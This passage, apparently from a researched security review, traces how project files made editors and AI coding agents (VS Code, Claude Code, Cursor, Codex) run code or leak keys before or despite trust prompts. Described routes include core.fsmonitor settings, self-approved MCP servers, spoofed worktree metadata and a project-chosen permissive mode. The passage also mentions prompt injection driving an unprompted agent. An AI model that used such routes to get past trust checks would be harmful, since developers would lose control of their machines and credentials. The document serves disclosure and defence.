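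These results assume that the user has already left restricted mode. Lin and colleagues accept that staying in it could prevent the attacks, but argue that it disrupts normal work and "defeats the purpose of installing extensions". In their conference slides, they call it "not a full solution" for the same reason. They object to the disruption, and did not test whether code could escape restricted mode. The mode is less disruptive for someone who only wants to read a stranger's project than for someone who has to work on it.

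The figures are from early 2023, before coding agents were common, and don't measure how many extensions are vulnerable now. They show how much a trusting user depended on each extension's developers. The researchers notified the developers of all 21 extensions. Six confirmed the flaws, and three had released fixes by publication. Across the marketplace, 40% of extensions had not been updated in more than two years.

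## Git commands that ran before the prompt, 2021–2022

Microsoft wrongly declared VS Code's built-in Git extension safe in untrusted folders, so the extension ran Git as soon as a folder opened, before the trust prompt appeared. In 2021, one researcher and a team of two independently found that a project could use this to run code. JetBrains' editors had the same flaw.

### How a status query runs a program

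Editors run a Git status query to find which files have changed since the last recorded version, so they can highlight them. Checking every file is slow in a large project, so Git lets users name a helper program that tracks changes. The setting core.fsmonitor holds the helper's command. If it is set, Git runs that command and then examines only the files the helper lists.

In *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* (March 2022), the security researcher Justin Steven showed through tests that Git starts the helper when it runs a status query or adds, commits or checks out files.

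Many other Git settings also specify programs for Git to run, for example to connect to a server or compare two versions of a file, but most take effect only when the user takes a specific action. Git's own hooks also wait for an event, such as a commit, and on many systems the hook file must also be executable. An attacker gains more from core.fsmonitor because the query that triggers it is the one an editor is most likely to make unprompted.

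Git reads configuration for the machine, the user and the repository. Repository settings override user settings, which override machine settings, as the code-analysis company SonarSource explains. A user who has never set core.fsmonitor is therefore still exposed to a value in somebody else's .git directory.

### Why an archive carries the settings and a clone does not

When a user clones a repository, Git creates a .git directory on the user's machine and writes a new local configuration there. The server supplies the files and history but not the settings. Git also doesn't allow a .git directory to be committed as part of a project, so nobody can distribute one that way for others to clone.

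Git's developers treat any hole in this barrier as a flaw in Git. Steven gives the example of CVE-2014-9390, which let a malicious server overwrite files in the user's .git directory on case-insensitive file systems.

Unlike cloning, unpacking an archive restores the sender's .git directory, including any commands in its configuration. The attacker has to persuade the victim to take a whole folder instead of cloning a repository, which rules out most everyday use of public repositories. But a job applicant who receives a take-home exercise as a compressed file would have little reason to be suspicious.

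Steven used this distinction to assign responsibility. If a server can plant settings during a clone, he considered that a vulnerability in Git, but if an editor runs Git in a directory that a stranger prepared, he considered the editor vulnerable because Git is behaving as documented. Some of the vendors he contacted disagreed and thought Git's developers should make it safe to run Git in an untrusted repository. Steven saw the appeal of a single fix for everyone but doubted that it was possible.

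### VS Code and the JetBrains editors

SonarSource's researchers recorded the programs that VS Code started when it opened a folder. Git ran several times before the trust prompt appeared. Some of these calls only located the repository, but one, a status query, ran whatever command core.fsmonitor contained. In the demonstration, a developer unpacked an archive and opened the folder, and the project's command ran immediately, so declining the prompt could not have prevented it. According to SonarSource, VS Code's developers ran the queries early because they wanted to show useful information as soon as the editor opened.

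Microsoft cataloged the flaw as CVE-2021-43891 and fixed it in December 2021 by changing the declaration so that the Git extension stays off until the user trusts the folder. Sources differ on which version first included the fix. Steven gives 1.63.1. SonarSource lists versions before 1.63.1 as vulnerable, but says elsewhere that the patch is included from 1.63.2. Both sources' accounts agree that 1.63.2 has the fix, so requiring that version is the safer check for old installations.

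JetBrains announced its trust prompt in March 2021, but its editors' Git plugin ran Git commands before the user answered the prompt. When Steven reported the problem in September, JetBrains already had a report of it. SonarSource and Steven both say version 2021.3.1 fixed it by keeping Git off until the user trusts the project. SonarSource lists the flaw as CVE-2022-24346, but Steven lists it as CVE-2022-24345.

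Both companies therefore chose to hold back Git queries until the user trusts the project. They could instead have kept the early queries and overridden core.fsmonitor, which would have let users see Git information in restricted mode. SonarSource approved of Microsoft's choice because the Workspace Trust documentation is clear about the risks of trusting a project.

Two other editors were still vulnerable when Steven published. Visual Studio 2019 could run a project's code even after the user had seen a warning and decided not to open the project. GitHub's Atom had no trust prompt, and GitHub accepted the risk.

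### Terminals, where nobody asks about trust

Many developers set up their shell prompt to show the current Git branch and whether there are uncommitted changes. The shell runs Git each time it displays the prompt, so a user could trigger a malicious Git setting just by moving into a folder. Steven found the problem in five tools that add this information to the prompt, including a script that Git's developers distribute.

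A terminal has no trust decision, so its developers would have to add one before they could use gating. The fish shell uses sanitizing instead. Since version 3.4.0, released in March 2022, it has overridden core.fsmonitor whenever it runs Git for the prompt. SonarSource advised users to turn off Git information in their prompts when they handle untrusted files.

A tool can also avoid running Git. In the comments on LWN's *Git security fixes released* (2022), one reader described a small program that finds the branch name by reading Git's files directly, which can't trigger a command in the configuration. This may be enough for a tool that needs only the branch name, but it does not report which files have changed, and the reader conceded that it would probably fail in some repository layouts.

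### Shared machines and the ownership check

In April 2022 Git's developers fixed a related flaw, CVE-2022-24765, which involved another person on the same machine instead of a project from elsewhere.

When a user runs Git in a folder that isn't a repository, Git searches the parent folders for a .git directory. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* explains that someone else with an account on the machine could exploit this search by putting a .git directory in a shared location above the victim's folder, such as the top of the C: drive on Windows. Git would then read the attacker's settings and run the attacker's commands as the victim, who didn't have to download or open anything.

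Since version 2.35.2, Git stops searching for a repository when it reaches a directory that belongs to a different user. People who need to work in someone else's repository can list it in the new safe.directory setting.

The check tests who owns the files on this machine, which is weak evidence of who wrote them. A user who unpacks a stranger's archive normally becomes the owner of everything in it, including the .git directory, so the check passes.

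Even this narrow change caused some builds to fail, according to LWN readers, because some build systems run Git as an administrator on files that belong to an ordinary user. Another release followed within days and, according to one reader, effectively let users turn the change off.

### Repositories inside repositories

Git doesn't let people commit a .git directory, but it does let them commit a bare repository as part of another project. A bare repository, the kind servers use to store projects, has no working copy of the project's files and no .git directory. Its configuration and history sit directly in its main folder under ordinary names. An ordinary clone of the outer project therefore includes the bare repository's configuration, and Git uses that configuration when someone runs a command inside the subfolder.

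Steven's advisory drew attention to these embedded bare repositories, although another researcher had described a version of the attack in 2019. The attack meant that "clone, don't unpack" was no longer a complete defense. Steven found that in older versions of VS Code, a project's editor settings could help trigger the attack, so cloning and opening the project was enough to set it off.

Choo (2022), who worked on Git at Google, raised the problem on Git's public mailing list on 6 April in *Bare repositories in the working tree are a security risk* and set out four responses. Git could refuse to write an embedded bare repository to disk, detect one during integrity checks so that hosting sites could reject it, or ignore it and use the surrounding repository. The developers could also leave the code unchanged and warn users, but Choo thought this unreasonable because people would have to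 inspect every repository before cloning it.

The main objection was that some projects embed bare repositories for good reasons. For example, libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories, includes several as test data. Derrick Stolee pointed out that the project could not easily comply with a ban, since the test data would remain in its history even if it were deleted now.

A colleague of Choo's suggested that Git stop recognizing bare repositories unless the user named one explicitly. Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, tried this with a tiny code change, and many of Git's own tests failed. Most could be fixed just by naming the repository, but in one case naming it changed what the command did. Taylor Blau added that GitHub stores every repository in bare form, so the operators of such sites would have to alter every Git command their servers run.

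The developers also disagreed about how much searching for a surrounding repository would slow Git down. Emily Shaffer had tried a similar search for another purpose and seen Git's test suite take three to five times as long. Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason had timed the search on a system with a notoriously slow file system and could not detect a difference.

Blau was not entirely convinced that Git had to change, because an attacker would have to get the victim to clone the project, enter the right subfolder and run Git there. If it did change, Blau wanted Git to keep working in embedded repositories but ignore nearly all of their configuration, with a list of exceptions for users who needed it. Choo worried that such a half-working state would confuse people and leave room for other attacks.

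The result was a setting called safe.bareRepository, added in Git 2.38 in October 2022. Its value is either "all", which lets Git work in any bare repository it finds, or "explicit", which limits Git to those the user names in the command or in an environment variable. In the cover letter for the change on the Git mailing list, Choo reasons that a user who names a repository is not confused about which one Git is using. Git ignores the setting in a repository's own configuration, because otherwise an embedded repository's configuration could allow Git to work in it.

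The default remained "all", so the setting protected only people who knew to change it. Choo suggested that a third value, blocking only embedded repositories, might eventually be a safe default, but Git's documentation still lists two values. In April 2026, Schindelin (2026, *safe.bareRepository*) submitted a patch to make "explicit" the default in Git 3.0, and Git's *Upcoming breaking changes* now lists the change. Git 3.0 is not out yet. On 2 December, Nesbitt (2026, *This Week in Source Control*) reported that the first preview of Git 2.98 was out, with two more releases due between it and 3.0.

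The new default will not protect people who open archives. In September 2026, after the flaw had returned in coding agents, *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, from the security vendor grith, tested a folder that arrived with an ordinary .git directory and a hostile core.fsmonitor value. The command ran both under Git's default settings and with safe.bareRepository set to "explicit", but not when the tester overrode core.fsmonitor for that call. The test used a single version of Git, but the result follows from the setting's design, because Git's developers deliberately exempted anything that looks like a normal .git directory.

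The two protections cover different routes, and neither covers the one used against VS Code.

| How the hostile configuration arrives | Ownership check (safe.directory) | safe.bareRepository set to "explicit" |
|---|---|---|
| In the .git directory of an archive the user unpacks | No protection, because the user owns the files | No protection, because the repository is not bare |
| In a bare repository embedded in a clone | No protection, because the user owns the files | Git refuses to use it |
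| In another user's .git directory higher up on a shared machine | Git refuses to use it | No protection, because the repository is not bare |

### Why the list of dangerous settings stays incomplete

Git could ignore every repository setting that names a program, an option developers had discussed before. Steven quotes a 2017 mailing list message warning that Git had a great many such settings. Developers would probably miss some or mislabel a new one if they had to label each unsafe setting, and disabling them all by default would disrupt many people's work.

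Shaffer raised the idea again in April 2022, proposing that Git might eventually separate the safe parts of a configuration from the unsafe parts. Hamano replied that a list of safe settings "fundamentally does not work", because a setting that looks safe today may turn out to be dangerous. Git's developers would then have to stop honoring it, and the update would break projects that relied on it. Hamano preferred to ignore the whole file if an attacker might have written it. Blau had trouble listing the settings that could run a command, and expected a clever attacker to find one that the developers had overlooked.

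LWN's readers had a similar argument. One proposed that Git accept commands only from the user's or administrator's configuration. Another objected because they turned on a tool for large files in selected repositories, and their employer kept shared shortcuts in its projects. The first reader then suggested a list of trusted repositories that could define commands. This would have put the gating inside Git, but Git's developers have not adopted it.

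According to SonarSource, the Git maintainers concluded that Git would always have potentially dangerous features that an attacker could reach this way, and that users had to change their expectations. People should treat running Git in a stranger's .git directory as running the stranger's code. Git's developers have been slow to document this in one place. According to Nesbitt, the 2.98 preview adds a manual page on the security boundaries Git enforces and what it leaves to the user.

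### What this means for gating and sanitizing

If nobody can list every dangerous Git setting, a tool that already asks about trust is safer if it doesn't start Git before the user grants that trust. Git then can't run a command from the configuration, even if the tool's developers don't know which settings are dangerous. For the same reason, SonarSource advised developers to turn off Git features that run without the user's consent instead of only overriding settings.

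If a program waits for the user to trust a project before running Git, someone who only wants to read the project loses just the branch name and the marks on changed files. But the protection works only if every part of the program waits. VS Code had a trust prompt and a restricted mode, and one extension with the wrong declaration bypassed both. The protection also ends when the user accepts the prompt, and from then on every setting in the local Git configuration applies.

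Sanitizing suits tools that have no trust decision, such as shell prompts, and tools that need Git at startup. Hamano's objection about broken projects is weaker here, because a tool that overrides settings for its own background queries doesn't change what happens when the user runs Git by hand. The tool can therefore be much stricter than Git itself.

The objection about missed settings still applies. Git's developers introduced core.fsmonitor in January 2018, so a list that was complete in 2017 would have missed the setting these attacks used. The tool's developers also don't control which version of Git the user has, and a newer version may have settings that their list lacks.

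Codeep's *v3.4.1* (2026), a release note for a small coding agent, illustrates the work involved in blocking dangerous Git settings. Codeep overrides about twenty settings and groups of settings on every Git call, a list the developer arrived at after seven rounds of trying to break it. It also has to cover submodules, which are repositories linked into a larger one, because their settings don't appear when Git lists the main repository's configuration. If Codeep can't read a configuration completely, it doesn't run Git. This fallback doesn't protect against a dangerous setting that Codeep reads but doesn't recognize.

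## Claude Code's startup flaws, July 2025 to May 2026

Over about ten months, researchers found flaws in several parts of Claude Code's startup sequence, similar to the VS Code flaw in which one extension ran before the user answered the trust prompt. Check Point reported the first three, SonarSource found more, and people reporting through HackerOne, a vulnerability disclosure service, found the last two.

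The table lists the six main flaws. GHSA numbers identify advisories on GitHub, and the last column uses the four failures described earlier.

| Flaw | Reported to Anthropic | Fix and announcement | First fixed version | Severity | What the project controlled | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | 21 July 2025 | Fix 26 August, advisory 29 August 2025 | 1.0.87 | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) | Hook commands | Unexpected execution after acceptance |
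| CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | Fix 22 September, advisory 3 October 2025 | 1.0.111 | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) | MCP server commands and their approval | Pre-trust execution |
| CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | Fix December 2025, advisory 21 January 2026 | 2.0.65 | 5.3 (CVSS 4.0) | The address that received the user's access key | Same ordering mistake, but no project code ran |
| SonarSource's project-settings finding | Not public | Fix by 16 December 2025 | 2.0.71 | Not given | A key-helper command and hook commands | Pre-trust execution |
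| CVE-2026-33068 | Not public | Advisory 19 March 2026 | 2.1.53 | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1), 7.7 (CVSS 4.0) | The permission mode | Project supplied the answer |
| CVE-2026-40068 | Not public | Advisory 24 April 2026 | 2.1.84 | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1), 7.7 (CVSS 4.0) | Git worktree metadata and hook commands | Project supplied the answer, so hooks ran without a prompt |

The severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 calculate scores differently, so the 5.3 can be compared with the 7.7s but not with the 8.8s.

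The scores are also a poor guide to timing. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) both list 8.8, although a user could avoid only the first flaw by declining the trust prompt. CVSS 3.1 records only whether the victim has to do something, and starting Claude Code in the folder counts.

### Hooks that ran after a vague prompt

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes Check Point's three findings. Donenfeld and Vanunu began with Claude Code's shared project settings file. They argue that reviewers tend to treat such files as metadata and check them less carefully than code. An attacker could therefore include a malicious setting in a pull request (a proposed set of changes) that also contained useful work.

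Anthropic had recently added hooks. The researchers gave a project a session-start hook that opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for a malicious command. They then started Claude Code in the project's folder.

The trust dialog appeared first. It warned about reading files and said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". During a normal session, Claude Code asked for confirmation before running a shell command, so the researchers expected it to ask about the hook too. When they accepted the dialog, the calculator opened immediately, with no further prompt.

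The hook ran only after the user accepted the trust dialog, so a user who declined was safe. According to the advisory that GitLab reproduces, the dialog did not warn users clearly enough that accepting would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without additional confirmation.

Two things make the mistake more likely. The title of Check Point's article lists two CVE numbers for three findings. The hooks finding has only a GHSA number, so a reader can easily attach CVE-2025-59536 to it. SonarSource also later found a different flaw in which hooks did run before the dialog.

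Anthropic worked on the fix with the researchers and completed it 36 days after their report. Version 1.0.87 had a more explicit warning, but hooks still ran as soon as the user accepted. Anthropic told the researchers that it planned to add finer controls in the following months.

Replacing the misleading warning with a better one was a reasonable fix because it let users make an informed choice, but the fix depended on later versions keeping the wording. According to Adversa AI, version 2.1 replaced the detailed warning with a shorter question that did not mention MCP servers. Adversa AI based its TrustFall complaint on this change. The shorter text does mention executing files, so it still covers the narrow point in the 2025 advisory.

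### MCP servers that started before the answer

The improved warning told users that commands in the project's MCP configuration might run, which made it harder to trick someone into accepting. Check Point's researchers therefore looked for a way to run a command without the user's consent.

They found two settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance. One approves every server the project defines, and the other approves servers by name. The project's own settings file could contain either setting, so whoever defined a server could also approve it on the user's behalf.

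The table shows what happened when a user opened such a project before and after the fix.

| Step | Before version 1.0.111 | From version 1.0.111 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user starts Claude Code in a cloned folder | The user starts Claude Code in a cloned folder |
| 2 | Claude Code reads the project's settings, which approve the project's own servers | Claude Code reads the same settings |
| 3 | Claude Code starts the servers without waiting for the trust decision | Claude Code shows the trust dialog and starts no servers |
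| 4 | The project's commands run while the dialog is still unanswered | The user accepts or declines |
| 5 | The user accepts or declines, but the commands have already run | Claude Code starts the servers only if the user accepted |

In Check Point's test, the command ran before the user could read the trust question, and the calculator opened on top of the unanswered dialog.

The project's settings could approve MCP servers in place of the user, bypassing Claude Code's separate prompt for them. Claude Code then acted on that approval before the user had responded to the trust dialog. Anthropic corrected the order. Donenfeld and Vanunu explain that servers can no longer run before the user's approval, even if the project's settings file approves them.

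After the fix, a project could still approve its own servers. According to Anthropic, that approval counts once the user trusts the folder. A user who accepts the trust dialog in a stranger's project may therefore never see the separate prompt about its servers. Adversa AI lists this as the remaining gap, while Anthropic holds that accepting the dialog covers the whole project configuration.

A user can still block a server they distrust, because a rejection in any settings file overrides an approval. A project therefore can't approve a server that the user has rejected by name, but the user has to know the name before opening the project.

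Anthropic fixed the flaw in 19 days, the shortest time for any of Check Point's three reports. The advisory of 3 October, as reproduced by GitLab, attributes it to a bug in the trust dialog and does not mention MCP. Check Point did not publish the details until February 2026. The delay gave users time to update, but meanwhile developers of other agents could not learn from the advisory which feature to check in their own tools.

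### Requests that carried the user's access key

Check Point's third finding concerned the environment variable that tells Claude Code where to send its model requests. A project's settings file can set this variable, which companies use to route requests through their own gateway.

The researchers originally changed the address to study Claude Code's traffic. They sent it through a program on their own machine that recorded each request, and saw several requests go out before they could answer the trust dialog. These requests appeared to prepare the session and included recent commit messages and the names of files in the repository. Each one also carried the user's full access key in plain text.

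A project could therefore choose the address and receive the key before the user had decided anything. Declining the dialog would not have helped.

An attacker with a stolen key could run queries at the victim's expense. Donenfeld and Vanunu found a larger risk in Workspaces, a feature for organizing a team's use of Anthropic's service. Files stored in a workspace belong to the workspace, not to a single key. The service normally blocks downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers found a way around this using only the key. An attacker could read or delete colleagues' files, or add new ones.

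Stealing one key is usually less serious than running code on a developer's machine, but this key could expose a whole team's files, so the score of 5.3 looks low. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows that GitHub assigned the score. GitHub rated the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low and recorded no effect on any other system.

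#### What the fix changed

Accounts of the fix conflict. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now makes no network requests until the user has accepted the trust dialog, while Adversa AI lists the fix as blocking the setting in project files. Blocking the setting would stop a project from choosing the address even after the user accepts, whereas delaying requests would not. The NVD entry gives the fixed version but doesn't describe the change.

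Later evidence supports Check Point's account. According to Anthropic's documentation, most environment variables in a project's shared settings file take effect once the user trusts the folder. However, a project can set the variables that control the export of telemetry (data about how the tool is used) only to a few values that turn the export off.

Backslash's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don't Expect* (2026) reports July 2026 tests of versions up to 2.1.220. The security firm found that the early requests had stopped, but an address chosen by the project still applied in trusted folders and in headless runs. Anthropic rated the firm's report "Informative".

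The fix therefore addressed when Claude Code sends the key, but still let the project influence where the key goes. Few people who agree to trust a folder are likely to realize that they are also letting the project influence where their credentials are sent.

The date of the fix is also uncertain. Check Point gives 28 December 2025, two months after its report. But the flaw was fixed in version 2.0.65, and SonarSource describes fixes in version 2.0.71 that were in place by 16 December. If Anthropic released the versions in order, this flaw was also fixed by 16 December, and Check Point's date may be when Anthropic confirmed the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* records no known exploitation as of 21 January 2026, the day the flaw became public.

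### Settings that ran commands before the dialog

In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry describes how SonarSource applied its VS Code method to Claude Code, recording what the program did before the trust dialog. The company found unsafe Git commands, as well as project settings that could run commands at that stage.

One of these settings specifies a script that supplies the user's access key. Claude Code ran this script at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a project could substitute its own command and Claude Code would run it.

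The other route was through hooks, which a project could configure to run before the dialog. The user's answer therefore made no difference, unlike in Check Point's hooks finding, where the command ran after the user accepted.

According to Nizry, Anthropic's patches delayed these operations until the user accepts. Nizry recommends this gating for anything that executes commands or loads potentially dangerous settings. Nizry lists 2.0.71 as the fixed version but gives no report date, CVE number or severity score for the settings flaw.

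To contact the model, Claude Code has to obtain a key and then send it, and a project could influence both steps. In version 2.0.65, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from sending the key before the trust decision. Nizry's account suggests that the key helper, a command that a project could set to fetch the key, was not fixed until 2.0.71. If so, Claude Code briefly continued to run that command before the trust decision, even though it no longer sent the key that early.

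Anthropic had also made two related fixes earlier, rewriting the warning about project commands in August 2025 and making MCP servers wait in September, but neither covered every way a hook could start.

Other programs could cause the same problem even when Claude Code handled its own settings correctly. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-65099* (19 November 2025) concerns Yarn, another JavaScript package manager. Claude Code checked Yarn's version number during startup. Yarn read the project's configuration for it before returning the number, and that configuration could make Yarn run code before the user had accepted the trust dialog.

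Checking another program's version number looks even more harmless than the Git status query in VS Code, but it was dangerous for the same reason, because the other program reads configuration from the folder it runs in. An audit of Claude Code's own settings would not have revealed the flaw. The developers also had to check every program that Claude Code started, including those maintained by other companies or projects.

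### A setting that suppressed the prompt

The two flaws from 2026 affected whether the trust dialog appeared. In the first, CVE-2026-33068, the project controlled Claude Code's permission mode, which determines what the agent can do without asking. In the most permissive mode, the agent runs everything without a prompt except actions that the user or an administrator has explicitly restricted.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code determined the permission mode from all the settings files, including the project's, before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. If the project's file selected the most permissive mode, Claude Code silently skipped the dialog the first time the user opened the folder.

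The choice of mode came from the project that the dialog was meant to ask about. Skipping the dialog could make sense if the user had chosen the mode, since that user would already have accepted a great deal of risk. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, classifies the flaw as a security decision that relies on untrusted input.

The consequences differed from those of the earlier flaws. The advisory describes a greater risk that the agent will use its tools without the user's consent, but no command that starts automatically. The model still has to request an action, which an attacker could try to cause through prompt injection. The model might resist, but if it didn't, no permission prompt would interrupt the agent.

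Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53. Adversa AI again describes the fix as blocking the setting in project files. This too is doubtful, because Anthropic says a project's settings could still select the mode until version 2.1.257.

Adversa AI's own test supports Anthropic's account. The test used version 2.1.129, released between those two versions, and a project that selected the permissive mode. The trust dialog appeared, followed by a separate warning in red text. The warning's default answer was to exit, so a user who pressed Enter without reading it did not enter the mode.

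Anthropic first restored the trust dialog and only later made Claude Code ignore the project's request for the mode.

The last stage closed a possible gap in the red warning. According to Anthropic's current settings reference, Claude Code remembers when a user has accepted this warning and does not show it again. If older versions did the same, a user who had accepted it while working on their own code would have seen only the trust dialog, which covers the folder and not the permission mode, when a stranger's project requested the mode.

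### A folder that passed for a trusted one

With CVE-2026-40068, an attacker's project could get past the trust dialog by making a new folder look like one the user had already trusted, with no need to change a setting.

The flaw involved Git worktrees, which let a developer keep several versions of a repository in separate folders. The folders share one history, and a file in the metadata records where the shared data is. A tool can follow that file to recognize that a new worktree belongs to a repository the user already knows. Without such a check, a developer who creates a worktree for each task would get a trust prompt every time.

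Claude Code used this file to decide whether a folder was trusted, but it did not check that the file's contents were genuine. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), a malicious repository could point the file at a folder the user had already trusted. Claude Code then skipped the trust dialog and immediately ran the hooks in the malicious project's settings file. As in the MCP flaw, the project's code ran before the user had made a trust decision about it.

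The attacker had to know or guess the path of a folder that the victim had trusted. This is hard when the victim is a stranger, but easier at a company where everyone keeps the same repositories in the same place. MITRE's *CVE-2026-40068* lists no known exploitation as of 6 May 2026, the day after the official record appeared.

Claude Code keeps saved answers outside the project, but the flaw still let a project influence which answer Claude Code looked up. To be safe, a tool must also identify a folder without relying on unverified information from that folder.

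The NVD entry lists versions 2.1.63 through 2.1.83 as affected, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in 2.1.84. The flaw entered Claude Code after Anthropic had fixed CVE-2026-33068 in 2.1.53, so earlier repairs to the trust dialog could not have removed it. The public descriptions identify the missing validation but don't explain the new check. OSV's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.7, the same as the suppressed prompt.

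### Individual fixes and general rules

Adversa AI criticized Anthropic for treating the flaws separately. It counted three patches in six months for dangerous settings in project files, and argued that each patch addressed only the reported setting and that nobody audited the practice of accepting such settings from projects.

The record partly supports this. The same project file could set hooks, server approvals, the key's destination, the key helper and the permission mode, and outside researchers found these flaws one at a time. The two corrections to Adversa AI's list of fixes strengthen its case, because the settings it described as blocked remained available to projects for longer than it thought.

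In another respect, the criticism is too broad. Anthropic delayed all network requests until after the user accepted the trust prompt, which protected more than the one setting Check Point had used. Blocking dangerous settings in project files would not have stopped Yarn from running code, because the danger came from Yarn's own configuration. It would not have corrected the worktree check either, although blocking project hooks would have removed that flaw's immediate effect.

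By autumn 2026, Anthropic had documented more general rules. Claude Code waits until the user trusts the folder before applying a project's rules that allow actions, access to additional directories, new plugin sources and most environment variables. It never accepts some other settings from a project's shared file, including minor ones such as those that relabel the model menu or remap the user's keys.

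Like VS Code's extension declarations, these rules fail if the developers put even one dangerous setting in the wrong group. They also don't cover the programs that Claude Code starts or how it identifies a folder, so those need their own checks.

Users with automatic updates received the fixes. Those who update manually need version 2.1.84 or later for all the fixes in the first table, and 2.1.257 or later to prevent a project from selecting the most permissive mode.

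## Tools that asked no question: editor defaults and unattended runs, 2025–2026

Most of Claude Code's startup flaws were ways to bypass its trust prompt. By contrast, the code editor Cursor shipped with its trust prompt turned off, OpenAI's Codex acted on a project's settings without asking, and agents on build servers ran with no user present to answer a prompt.

### Cursor's default

Cursor, made by Anysphere, inherited tasks and Workspace Trust from VS Code. A project can set a task to start when someone opens the folder, and with Workspace Trust off, Cursor ran it immediately.

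Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) reported this on 10 September 2025. The command ran without a prompt and with the user's privileges. A task file is an ordinary project file, so it arrives with a normal clone, whereas the Git attack on VS Code required the victim to unpack an archive. Oasis Security also pointed out how much an attacker could reach from a developer's laptop, including cloud keys, access tokens and logged-in sessions with online services.

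Anysphere told the researchers that Workspace Trust disables AI and other features, according to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025). In later guidance, the company explains that restricted mode "breaks AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for" and recommends a basic text editor for untrusted repositories.

The company is right that restricted mode, which disables AI features, is of little use to someone who chose Cursor for them, and VS Code doesn't run agents in untrusted folders either. But only users who decline the trust prompt end up in restricted mode. Those who accept it keep every feature and only have to click once per project. The complaints about VS Code's dialog in 2021 show that people resent even that, although Cursor's guidance doesn't give this as a reason.

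Anysphere also had the narrower option of shipping Cursor with automatic tasks turned off. A separate setting does this, and Oasis Security suggested that users consider it. Opening a folder would then not have started these tasks, and the AI features would have kept working. Extensions could still have run project code, since Workspace Trust is the setting that restricts them.

The advice to use a text editor requires users to decide whether to trust a project before opening it, without an on-screen reminder. It is also unsuitable for the people who most need help with unfamiliar code, such as a job applicant with a take-home exercise. A basic editor is not always safe either, as Vim's modeline flaws showed.

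According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the company's agent can edit most project files freely but needs the user's approval to change configuration files such as the workspace settings. By default, Cursor doesn't ask for similar approval when a stranger's repository already contains such a file.

In 2026 Anysphere fixed one related gap. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) reports that Cursor versions before 3.0.0 could run hooks from a Claude Code settings file in the project without dedicated approval. These hooks ran when the agent finished a turn, later than a folder-open task. The file could come with a malicious project, or the agent could create it during a session. A user who checked only Cursor's own configuration files would have missed this file.

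#### Advice to users and the current default

Oasis Security advised users to turn on Workspace Trust and its startup prompt, and to open unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment or a program that only displays files. It also told companies to search their projects for tasks that start when the project is opened, which is sensible because attackers have used such tasks in real campaigns. In a second post, the firm recommended limiting the access tokens and keys available to the editor, which helps even if a user forgets the other precautions.

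Anysphere published the new guidance it had promised Oasis Security but left Workspace Trust off by default. The 2025 guidance introduced everything on the page as "our default and recommended settings", which, read literally, recommends leaving Workspace Trust off. A copy of Cursor's documentation, dated 26 June 2026 by Tech Dev Notes (2026), still describes Workspace Trust as "disabled by default", as does Cursor's current page. Companies can enforce the Workspace Trust setting on employees' machines through device management software.

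Cursor's terminal agent asks users whether they trust a workspace, so a developer can get a prompt in the terminal but none in Cursor's editor for the same project. In a forum thread titled *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user who works in many folders complained about having to click through the terminal prompt each time. GitHub's terminal agent, Copilot CLI, also asks users to confirm that they trust the files in a folder when a session starts.

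### Codex and the location of the user's settings

Codex normally keeps a user's settings in a folder in their home directory, but an environment variable can change its location. Codex also loaded environment variables from a file in the project. Check Point's Mill and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-61260* that a project could therefore make Codex use a settings folder inside the project. Codex then treated the project's settings as the user's own and immediately started the MCP servers they named.

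The user only had to run Codex in the cloned repository. In the comparable Claude Code flaw, the trust dialog was on the screen while the commands ran, but Codex showed nothing. It also didn't check the commands again when they changed, so an attacker could get a harmless entry accepted into a project and replace it later.

Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025. OpenAI released a fix 13 days later in version 0.23.0, which prevents a project's environment file from moving the settings folder into the project. Mill and Vanunu tested the fix and found that it worked.

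OpenAI fixed this by blocking the route rather than adding a trust prompt. A prompt alone might not have been enough because, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex loads the user's own hooks whether or not the user trusts the project. Settings mistaken for the user's own would therefore escape a trust check. Claude Code's worktree flaw was similar because it let a new folder pass as one the user had already trusted.

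NVD's *CVE-2025-61260 Detail* lists version 0.23.0 as vulnerable, while Check Point names it as the fixed version. Check Point is probably right because it tested the fix, but users can avoid the uncertainty by installing any later version.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) dates the official entry to 14 April 2026, eight months after the fix, and gives a severity of 9.8. Under CVSS 3, a score that high means the scorer assumed the victim doesn't have to do anything. Claude Code's hooks and MCP flaws scored 8.8, although victims had to do much the same thing in all three cases. The difference in scores is therefore weak evidence of which tool was more dangerous.

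### Why headless runs are a separate problem

Moving the trust prompt earlier during startup doesn't help if nobody can answer it. A build server runs automated jobs on a project, such as testing each proposed change. A team can also run an agent there for tasks such as reviewing pull requests or sorting bug reports.

When an unattended agent reaches the point where it would normally ask about trust, it can refuse to continue, which is safe but breaks jobs that worked before. It can assume the project is trusted, which keeps the jobs running but lets the project's configuration take effect unreviewed. Or it can follow a policy that the person who set up the job chose in advance. A policy can be as simple as a flag that declares the folder trusted, or it can specify which configuration to load and which commands to allow.

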